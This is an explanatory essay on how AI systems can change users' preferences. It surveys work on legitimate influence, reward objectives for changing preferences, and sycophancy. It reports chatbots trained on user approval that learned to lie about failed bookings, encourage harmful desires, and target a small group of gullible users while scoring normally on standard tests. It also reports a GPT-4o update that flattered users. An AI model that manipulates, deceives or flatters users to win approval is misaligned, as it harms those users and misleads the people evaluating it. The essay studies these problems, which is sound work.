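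Since all three end up with the same taste, the taste can't explain why Daniel's change seems fine and Elsa's doesn't. Ammann's explanation is that Daniel directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult then weakened her ability to leave. Finley's case is mixed. Nobody forced Finley to watch the videos, but Finley didn't go looking for jazz either. The recommender also served the company's financial interests and may have encouraged compulsive watching.

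Mara's case looks most like Finley's. The boy's case is more awkward because he didn't direct his schooling and couldn't leave. On these two features alone, a compulsory school does worse than a companion Mara can delete, and Ammann lists education among the cases the account still has to deal with. A good defence of schools is that reading helps children direct their own lives later, but this relies on the result of schooling rather than the way the school brought it about.

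Some people also direct a change by giving up the power to reverse it. A drinker may check himself into a clinic because it won't let him out for 28 days. Ammann concedes that a test of legitimacy would rule out some changes that most of us would welcome, such as making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button, and accepts this for fear of something worse.

### Four conditions

Accounts of this kind usually set four conditions: the person knew about the influence, it gave her reasons, she could refuse it, and she could undo it. The economist was supposed to be able to judge the process without deciding whether friends are better for Mara than a chatbot, so he should be able to check each condition without deciding that.

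Awareness is the easiest condition to check without judging the new tastes themselves. Suppose a company tried forty versions of its AI's goodnight message on a user, Mara, kept the one that made her stay longest and never told her. She was unaware of the influence, whether or not her new tastes are good. But awareness alone is weak evidence of whether a change is good. Smokers can know that nicotine is addictive and still get hooked, and a girl can become kind by copying her grandmother without noticing. We could ask instead whether Mara would keep her new tastes if she learned how she got them. But then we would again be relying on her later approval, and she might learn about the forty messages and not mind.

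The economist can check whether the companion told her anything false, but it is harder to judge the reasons it gave her. Suppose it tells her, truthfully, that it never cancels and that her friend Ann has cancelled three times this month. The economist can't judge whether this is a good reason to prefer the companion without a view about what friendship is worth. It is a good reason if reliability matters most in a friend, but a poor one if part of the value of a friend is that she has a life of her own.

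He can't use Mara's earlier preferences to settle this, because a change in someone's fundamental preferences is one that her earlier preferences and the new facts don't justify. The philosopher Agnes Callard suggests that a person can act on an inkling of a value she can't yet see clearly. That describes Daniel well, but people who join cults have inklings too, so having one doesn't show that the change is good.

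A change in tastes can make refusing a greater loss without making it any harder to do. Mara's utility is F + wC, where w is the number of evenings she would give up for one more session. With her earlier tastes (w = ½), losing the 12 sessions in T would be as bad as losing 6 evenings. With her later tastes (w = 2), it would be as bad as losing 24, though the process for cancelling is the same. If the larger loss means she can't refuse, then neither can a woman so happily married that nothing would persuade her to leave. An economist who calls one of these dependence and the other love has to judge the attachment. Without judging it, he can still check whether cancelling takes one click or a long phone call, and whether the companion pleads with her when she tries.

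Researchers could test whether the change is reversible by taking the companion away for three months and seeing whether w falls back towards ½. If it doesn't, that isn't in itself evidence of harm, since pupils can't unlearn how to read and we don't think worse of schools for it. We mind permanent changes mainly when we think they may be bad, so reversibility is a sensible precaution when we are unsure whether a change is good.

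An economist could ask people what they would accept instead of setting these conditions for everyone. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible preference changes from outright manipulation and stresses the importance of "preference-change preferences", which are preferences about how one's preferences change. Mara might accept growing fond of the companion through good conversations but object to the forty goodnight messages. She would need to say so before she signs up, because the companion could change this preference as well.

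Sharma and colleagues had to turn the distinction into instructions to look for distorted values in conversations with Claude. They required explicit evidence that the AI had caused the shift or the regret, so a user who said her therapist had changed her mind didn't count. Several of their signs of distortion applied only if the user later rejected the new value. Under those signs, Elsa would count only after she turned against the cult.

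### How often people change their answers anyway

An economist has to know that a preference really changed before asking whether the change was legitimate. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how much people's moral judgments vary when nobody is trying to influence them in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). This variation matters to developers because they often collect people's judgments only once and then train an AI system on them.

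In one study, people saw pairs of imaginary kidney patients and chose which of the two should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including how many children depended on the patient, how many years of life a transplant would add, and how much the patient used to drink. Each participant was meant to judge 60 pairs in each of five sessions, over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, in a shuffled order and layout so that people wouldn't remember them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

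On average, these participants gave an answer other than their most common one to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who tossed a coin at all ten showings would do so about 38 per cent of the time.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the switching wasn't just random noise, because people switched more on pairs they found difficult, when they took more features into account, and when they took longer to decide. But noise would produce at least the first of these patterns. Someone whose values never change but who makes small random errors will switch most often when the choice is close. In the kind of formula the researchers used, a person who scores one patient 3 points above the other picks that patient 95 per cent of the time, but only 62 per cent of the time if the gap is half a point.

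The better evidence comes from fitting a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed. If the disagreement came only from constant noise, sessions a day apart would disagree as much as sessions a week apart. But the correlation between time apart and agreement was weak, at −0.12.

Even where someone's judgments really shifted, Keswani and colleagues could not tell why. The 196 participants who gave the steadiest answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. The researchers conclude that they can't determine an individual's reasons from records of choices, and they recommend asking people to explain themselves.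 Explanations are imperfect evidence too. When Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) secretly swapped photographs of faces people had chosen for ones they had rejected, many people explained why they had picked the rejected face.

The participants were laypeople judging hypothetical cases over a few days, so the percentages may not carry over to Mara's tastes. Still, if a survey found that 15 per cent of companion users had changed their ranking of friends and sessions in a month, the companions might not have caused any of those changes. To learn how many people the companions had changed, researchers would need a comparison group of people who don't use one. Even that would not show whether the companions had changed people fairly.

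### Setting limits on influence

In their workshop paper *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) assume that any system people use regularly will shape what they want. They want to govern this influence rather than prevent all of it. In their model, a person's preferences and beliefs change over time along with the rest of the world, partly in response to what the AI system does and how its designers have set up the interaction. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, while staying within five constraints.

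"Bounded influence" is the most concrete of these. It compares the person's preferences under the system with those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. If Mara's w would have stayed at ½ without the companion, the gap in month t is |wₜ − ½|. The designers limit both the gap in any month and the sum of all the gaps.

The limit would help Mara somewhat. She prefers T to S only when w is above 7/8, so a limit of 0.3 would keep her preferring S, and the company couldn't win her approval of T just by raising w. But to set the limit, the designers have to know which months she is choosing between, because a limit of 0.4 would let the company reverse her ranking.

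The formulas also have odd effects. The monthly limit, which Kanwal and Tran describe as a limit on speed, applies to the distance from the baseline, so the companion could use all of it on the first day. The budget adds up the gaps, so a change of 1.5 that lasts a year uses 18, as does a change of 0.15 that lasts ten years. A small, lasting and welcome change would therefore use as much of the budget as a large, brief one. Because the formulas compare average preferences, a companion with an even chance of moving w to 0.1 or 0.9 would have a measured gap of zero, even though Mara prefers T at 0.9.

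Making someone a willing addict helps satisfy two other constraints. "Inner coherence" limits the conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper commitments. If Mara wants sessions but wishes she didn't, the companion can end the conflict by helping her want fewer or by making her happy to want them, and the measure improves equally either way. "Reflective endorsement" limits how dissatisfied she is at the end of the period, judged by the preferences she has by then, so making her happy with her new tastes helps satisfy this constraint too. The proposal therefore relies heavily on bounded influence to keep the company from producing the endorsement itself.

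The "epistemic integrity" constraint rules out a system that is expected to increase her factual errors. An economist can check this part of the reasons condition without taking a view on friendship. The last constraint, "empowerment under uncertainty", requires the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

Kanwal and Tran call these constraints "meta-preferences", a term they take from Franklin and colleagues, but designers would impose them whether or not Mara wanted them. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that other constraints are possible and that the limits, distance measures and baseline all involve value judgments. They also admit that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination.

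In those cases, someone has to decide what people should come to want. *Changing People's Preferences by the State and the Law* (2021) notes that people generally consider it illegitimate, even dangerous, for the state to change preferences deliberately, though markets change them radically all the time. A regulator who caps a company's influence on Mara can mostly avoid this objection, but it applies to one who chooses a baseline in which an addict recovers.

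### Opportunities and agreed rules

Some economists avoid these decisions by not judging preferences. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden defends a standard based on people's opportunities. On this view, giving someone more options is good for her whatever she turns out to want. A "responsible agent" treats all her choices as her own, including those she makes after her tastes have changed.

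This standard doesn't require anyone to choose between Mara's earlier and later tastes or measure both on one scale. It also deals well with sour grapes. When her friends stopped calling, she lost the chance to spend 12 evenings a month with them, and that loss counts even if she no longer cares.

Sugden was replying to Schubert (2015), who objected, in an article also called *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, that people who are unsure of their future preferences may want to limit their own options. Mara, for example, stays at S because she foresees that the unlimited plan would lead her to H, the month of heavy use. If the company withdrew H, she would upgrade and be better off by both her earlier and her later tastes. But by the opportunity standard, withdrawing H takes something away from her.

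Sugden answers that his standard allows for self-development and that Schubert overstates how often people want to constrain themselves. He is probably right about groceries and railways. People probably want limits more often with a product that changes how much they want it, though neither economist tested this.

A further problem is that a system that shapes choices can change which option Mara takes without changing the options themselves. When the system raised w and then lowered it again, she lost half her evenings and all her sessions, yet she had every opportunity to keep what she had each time. Sugden could say that these were her choices, and that respecting her means leaving her responsible for them. That is easier to accept when the seller doesn't control what she will want next.

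A system can also keep an option available while making it hard to find. If Mara asks the companion what to do on Friday and it lists her friend's invitation after thirty other ideas, she formally still has the opportunity. An economist who says she has really lost it must decide how much searching to expect of her, which is a judgment about the process.

Viktor Vanberg would have people agree on the rules under which they make their choices. This can work even when comparing outcomes doesn't. The earlier and the later Mara disagree about S and T, but both could support a rule against secret experiments on users. The earlier Mara wants to protect her friendships, and the later Mara doesn't want a rival company to turn her against the companion she now loves. Both fear that a company will secretly change what they care about, so their agreement isn't spurious.

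But agreement has authority only if people give it freely and know what they are agreeing to. If companions advise people on how to vote about companions, the vote must also meet the conditions of awareness, reasons and refusal. These may be easier to meet in a vote than in private conversation, because a town council can publish the arguments on both sides, forbid companions to campaign and hold the vote again in five years, but it can't supervise every conversation Mara has at night. If most residents have already talked to companions for years, though, the companies will have had a long time to shape their views before the campaign begins.

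## Which preferences do AI training objectives serve?

Developers train many AI systems by trial and error. They score a system's behaviour with a reward function and adjust the system to raise the score. When the score represents a person's preferences, they face the economist's problem of deciding which preferences to use. They often decide this without noticing, through practical choices such as when to ask users for a rating and how many future steps to count.

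In 2024, Micah Carroll and four colleagues published *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which presents a framework for making explicit which preferences an AI training objective serves. They used small invented examples and assumed they knew exactly how each person would react. The framework can show that an objective rewards manipulation in principle, but it doesn't measure how much any real system manipulates people.

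### When an action changes the judge

In the standard model of such training, each step starts with the world in a state s. The system takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and the person's reward function gives the step a score, R(s, a, s′). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over H steps, where H is called the horizon.

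Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she scores a step. An action, a, can now change both the state of the world, s, and θ, with probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). Each θ has its own reward function, Rθ, which can also score steps that happen while she is in a different cognitive state.

The main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and if the system later does nothing, he returns to his natural state. In his natural state, he scores doing nothing at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores doing nothing at −100 and being shown conspiracy theories at 100.

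| Policy over ten steps | Natural Bob's scores | Influenced Bob's scores | Scores of whichever Bob exists at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show conspiracies | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Always show them | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

Each version of Bob would want his own policy followed even while he was the other version. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best by every reachable reward function. A reward function is reachable if some policy could bring it about. Mara's choice between S and T is ambiguous. If P is also available and her original earlier and later tastes are the only ones she can have, the choice is no longer ambiguous, because P is best by both.

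Diana's case has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has exercised, she is full of energy and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. A formula that uses only the scores and how they change gives the same answer in both cases, so anyone who wants to treat them differently needs something else, such as a view about exercise and conspiracy theories or about how the two influences work.

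### Putting the person's mind into the model

An engineer might think the trouble comes from leaving Bob's mind out of the description of the world. The engineer could add θ to the state and use a single reward function that accounts for Bob's state of mind, just as it might account for the weather.

The engineer would soon have to score the step at which the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Natural Bob, present at the start of the step, scores it at −100, while influenced Bob, present at the end, would score it at 100. The larger model records both states of mind, but the engineer still needs a rule for reducing them to one number, or he has no score to train on. One such rule, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, is to always use the state of mind at the start of a step.

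They also prove that any rule for scoring whole histories can be rewritten as a standard model with one reward function. To do this, the engineer makes the state record everything that has happened so far and gives the full score as the reward at the end. Because the standard model can express every such rule, the engineer can't use it to choose among them.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and test several of them on Derek, a character adapted from Parfit's would-be poet. Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, even if it won't make him happy, but he never gets started. His AI assistant could motivate him, but once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and scores it at −10 a step. The table shows what each objective favours when Bob and Derek begin in their natural states and the horizon is longer than two steps.

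| Objective | Reward function that scores each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The one he has at that step | Shown conspiracies | Left alone |
| Final | The one he has at the end | Shown conspiracies | Made a poet until just before the end |
| Initial | The one he had at the start | Left alone | Made a poet |
| Natural-shifts | The one he would have had at that step without the system | Left alone | Made a poet |
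| Constrained | The one he has at that step, which the system may not influence | Left alone | Left alone |
| Myopic | The one he has now, for the next step only | Left alone | May be made a poet |
| Privileged | One the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All reachable ones | Left alone | Left alone |

**Real-time reward** judges each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, which seems fair. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long session come close to it, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. For Bob, always showing conspiracies earns −100 once and 100 at every later step, or 100(H − 2) in total over H steps. Never showing them earns 10H. Over two steps, never showing them earns more, 20 compared with 0. Over three steps, always showing them earns more, 100 compared with 30, and the gap grows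 with each additional step.

This total adds natural Bob's scores to influenced Bob's, so it requires a common scale, which Mara's choices couldn't provide. If we divide influenced Bob's scores by 100, he makes the same choices, but influence now totals −91 over ten steps and never catches up with leaving him alone. Asking each Bob how strongly he feels wouldn't solve the problem, because neither has any reason to stop exaggerating. Natural Bob could protect himself over ten steps by scoring his first exposure below −800, and influenced Bob could respond by doubling his own scores.

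Real-time reward can even favour an influence that a person always opposes. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who at first scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, he scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. He prefers inaction by 5 points both before and after, but ten steps of inaction earn 50, while ten steps of influence earn 0 + 9 × 20 = 180. The agreement criterion would rule this influence out.

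**Final reward** uses only the person's later preferences, so of the eight objectives it gives a system the most freedom to win approval by changing the person. Under this objective, influencing Bob is worthwhile even for a single step, because influenced Bob scores that step at 100. In Derek's case, the assistant keeps him writing almost to the end and then lets him stop, so that his ambition returns and he admires the poetry he hated writing.

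Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare finished answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward, because a persuasive answer may already have influenced the person judging it. They also list it under myopic reward, because developers often optimize for only one answer at a time. Both comparisons are loose, and which one fits depends on what counts as a step.

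**Initial reward** can still give an assistant an incentive to change people, even though the score ignores whatever they come to want. A developer might use this objective by learning a user's preferences once and then training a system on them permanently. Suppose that Derek, before he starts writing, scores each step as a poet at 10. Ten such steps earn the assistant 100, although the Derek who lives through them scores them at −100. The assistant earns this reward by putting him in a situation that destroys his original preference and then continuing to serve that preference.

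The same objective can also keep a person's initial preferences from changing. If Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and if he recovers by chance, it turns him back into one. Measuring his preferences again won't help if he is still a conspiracy theorist when the developer does so.

**Natural-shifts reward** is meant to avoid this problem by using the preferences a person would have developed without the system. Derek would have stayed ambitious, so the assistant still makes him a poet. **Constrained real-time reward** is stricter. It uses the person's actual preferences, but allows only policies under which those preferences develop as they would have without the system. This protects Derek, but it would also prevent a tutor from turning a boy who likes video games into a reader.

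**Myopic reward** leaves future effects out of the system's objective so that it can't plan to change anyone. The system can still change people by accident, and designers may misjudge how myopic it is. Suppose a video site always recommends the video that its model predicts will lead to the longest session. The site chooses one video at a time, but each prediction covers the rest of the session, so the system is less myopic than it seems. Carroll and colleagues show that if the site keeps retraining the model on the results and the predictions are accurate enough, it ends up making the same recommendations as a system that plans whole sessions.

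**Privileged reward** uses one set of preferences that the designers consider correct. In 2004, for example, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed using what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Designers can't put a user in that condition and ask her, so they have to estimate the answer, and two teams could disagree about it as the earlier and later Mara do. Even a good choice doesn't guarantee that the person keeps the chosen preferences, so choosing Derek's ambition still produces the same unhappy poet.

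### Looking further ahead

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of what happens to Bob under real-time reward. Their theorem covers cases with finitely many states, two reward functions and no chance events. The person starts with θ₀, one action permanently changes it to θ₁, and the system can reach a state where that action is available. The notation r̄(π, s, θ) stands for the long-run average score per step under policy π, starting from state s and reward function θ, with each step scored by the reward function the person has at the time.

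Suppose some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

for some ε above zero, where s₁ is the state just after the change and the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never change the person. Then, for a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes her.

If the changed person can be even slightly more satisfied per step than the unchanged one, each by their own scores, then a system that looks far enough ahead should change her, because the loss from changing her is fixed while the gain grows with every step. This result doesn't strictly cover Bob, because his change can be undone, but the arithmetic is the same. Turning him gains 90 a step in the long run and loses 200 once (his first exposure scores −100 instead of 100), so the gain makes up the loss after 200/90, or about 2.2 steps. An influence that lost 10,000 once and gained 1 a step would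 make up the loss after 10,000 steps.

The theorem doesn't show whether the change is good for her. It also depends on a common scale, and dividing influenced Bob's scores by 100 removes the advantage it relies on.

Shortening a system's planning horizon would stop it from planning to influence people slowly, but some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click today and makes readers trust the site less later, so a system that looks only one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a system that plans far enough ahead to avoid misleading headlines may also plan far enough ahead to make viewers addicted.

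There may be no safe direction in which to change a system's planning horizon. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step. Influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9 in the third, and the reward falls by 1 per step after that, eventually turning negative. Over five steps, doing nothing earns more in total, 5 to 4. Over six, influence earns more, 10 to 6, and its total remains higher through the fifteenth step. Over sixteen, doing nothing again earns more, 16 to 15. A developer who tested this system over five steps would find no problem, but could create one by extending the planning horizon to ten.

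### Never worse than doing nothing

ParetoUD is the proposal of Carroll and colleagues for allowing good influence without having to define it. (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability".) Write Vθ(π) for the expected total score of policy π when θ judges every step. A policy π is acceptable only if

Vθ(π) ≥ Vθ(inaction) for every reachable θ.

So a policy is acceptable only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person might come to have. The system must then choose an acceptable policy that is Pareto efficient, treating each reachable reward function as if it were a different person. Neither step compares scores between reward functions, so rescaling influenced Bob's scores doesn't change which policies qualify.

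The rule does allow some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. The cook Taylor might become prefers cooking, and the teacher prefers teaching, but both of them, and the undecided Taylor, think that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore permits the system to persuade Taylor to choose either career, but not to leave Taylor undecided. It doesn't determine which career the system should recommend.

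Under this rule, Bob's system must do nothing, because natural Bob ranks inaction above every other policy and one such reward function is enough to rule out the rest. That reward function counts however unlikely it is, as long as some policy could produce it. Diana's trainer must leave her on the couch for the same reason. As with the agreement criterion, the more ways a system could change someone, the more reward functions there are that could rule a policy out. Carroll and colleagues admit that the rule will often permit only inaction, and suggest that developers might then ask whether to build the system at all.

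The result also depends on what counts as inaction. For a chatbot, it could mean refusing to answer, giving a bland answer or not existing, while a news feed always has to put something first. In the example of misleading headlines, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, since a site that ranks stories by readers' votes would probably show it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary, but it decides the result. Readers who haven't yet lost trust in the site score the misleading headlines higher than ordinary news, so if those headlines had been the default, these readers' reward function would have ruled out switching to ordinary news.

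The same is true of Mara. Suppose her earlier and later tastes are the only reachable ones, and a company plans to move her to T (5 evenings, 12 sessions). If inaction leaves her at S (12 evenings, 4 sessions), the plan fails, because T scores 22 by her earlier tastes and S scores 28. But suppose that without this company she would have used a rival's companion and had 4 evenings and 12 sessions. That outcome scores 20 by her earlier tastes and 28 by her later ones, so T passes because it scores higher on both, at 22 and 29. A company could therefore meet the standard by showing that a competitor would have left her slightly worse off.

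### What counts as a person's current preferences?

All eight objectives assume that developers can learn the reward function a person has at a given moment. Kanwal and Tran, who extend the framework, give reasons to doubt that a person has only one such function. People have immediate wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and abstract values, and these can conflict. Mara may open the companion at midnight because she wants comfort, while thinking of herself as someone who keeps up with her friends. A developer who records her clicks will mostly learn about the want, and one who interviews her may learn about the commitment. Both could say they are serving her current preferences.

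How a question is asked also affects the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the odds are the same. A developer who asks "Did this help?" may therefore get a different reward function from one who asks "Would you want this again?"

Developers often use such answers to build a preference model like the one that Sharma and colleagues tested, and keep it fixed while they train the system. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that this overlooks how people respond once the system is in use. For instance, students may study differently once they have an AI tutor, so the tutor serves students unlike those whose ratings trained it. The position paper includes no experiment of this kind, but it suggests that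 developers can end up using earlier preferences just by failing to update their measurements.

### Training a chatbot on users' approval

The 2024 framework predicts that training on approval will favour getting approval in ways people wouldn't want. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training chatbots on the reactions of simulated users.

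The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained Llama towards the conversations that these simulated users liked most and away from those they liked least, then repeated the process with new conversations. They wrote about 128,000 prompts across four settings.

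| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Lie, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreeing with the user | Agree with extreme views |

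These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had behaved well in most settings. Versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model, changed similarly.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made 2 per cent of users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful support. The other 98 per cent gave sound feedback. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users while giving everyone else proper advice. The gameable users' backgrounds contained hints that they were gullible or overdependent, but the chatbot also learned to target them without such hints, as long as something distinguished them from other users. An average over all users would hardly show the problem, and the chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic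 language.

The remedies only partly worked. Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the chatbot's test scores. Removing conversations that another AI model judged harmful helped in several settings. When booking trips, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings, but learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in bad weather.

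The experiment shows that a chatbot trained this way can learn to identify and exploit a small group of users. It is much weaker evidence about lasting changes in what people want. In the therapy setting, the chatbot served a harmful desire that users already had. The advice setting comes closest to Bob's case, because users begin undecided and rate the chatbot well after enjoying the risky act, but Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic. Their training conversations were also only one or two steps long. When they tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much, so they couldn't test the horizon theorem's prediction.

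### Is users' approval to blame?

Researchers have usually blamed training on human preferences for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts some of the evidence. In a set of human preference data from Anthropic, whether an answer matched the user's views was among the best predictors of whether people preferred it. An earlier study had found sycophancy in models not yet trained on human preferences, but a later test of OpenAI's models did not reproduce the finding.

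In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation directly on three models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The base model has learned to predict text. Developers then train it on example answers to imitate, and after that on pairs of better and worse answers. Two of the three models had a further stage that rewarded answers a program could check. The table shows how often each model sided with a user who had stated an opinion.

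| Model | Base | After example answers | After preference pairs | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Most of the rise in sycophancy in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 came from training on example answers. In OLMo 3, the largest rise, nearly 12 points, came after preference training. Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure and whether it protects the user's self-image. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of the three models and three tests, by an average of 4.2 points. When tested on giving up correct answers under pressure, all three models were more sycophantic before they had seen any example answers.

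Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may matter more than people's preferences. This makes it harder to say whose preferences a system serves, because a model can learn to please users by imitating agreeable text, even if no one rewards it for their approval. But the study's three models are small, and it didn't test training on live user ratings, where Williams and colleagues found the greatest danger. The two results are compatible, because sycophancy can be present early and still get worse when a model is trained on users' approval.

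That seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when the company withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it flattered users too much. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users in early tests had seemed to like the update, while some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, so the episode is only suggestive evidence.

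Developers also publish rules about how their models should influence people. OpenAI's Model Spec says its models shouldn't flatter users or steer them to serve the model's own agenda. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude shouldn't encourage people to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Anthropic's rule is closest to a privileged reward, with the user's reflective judgment as the standard. An AI companion would fail that standard if its users wished they could stop using it.

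The rule gives less guidance about Mara once she is glad that she prefers the companion to her friends. If she had reflected on that reliance before she started using the companion, she would have rejected it, but now she might endorse it. To apply the rule to her, Anthropic would have to say when the reflection takes place.
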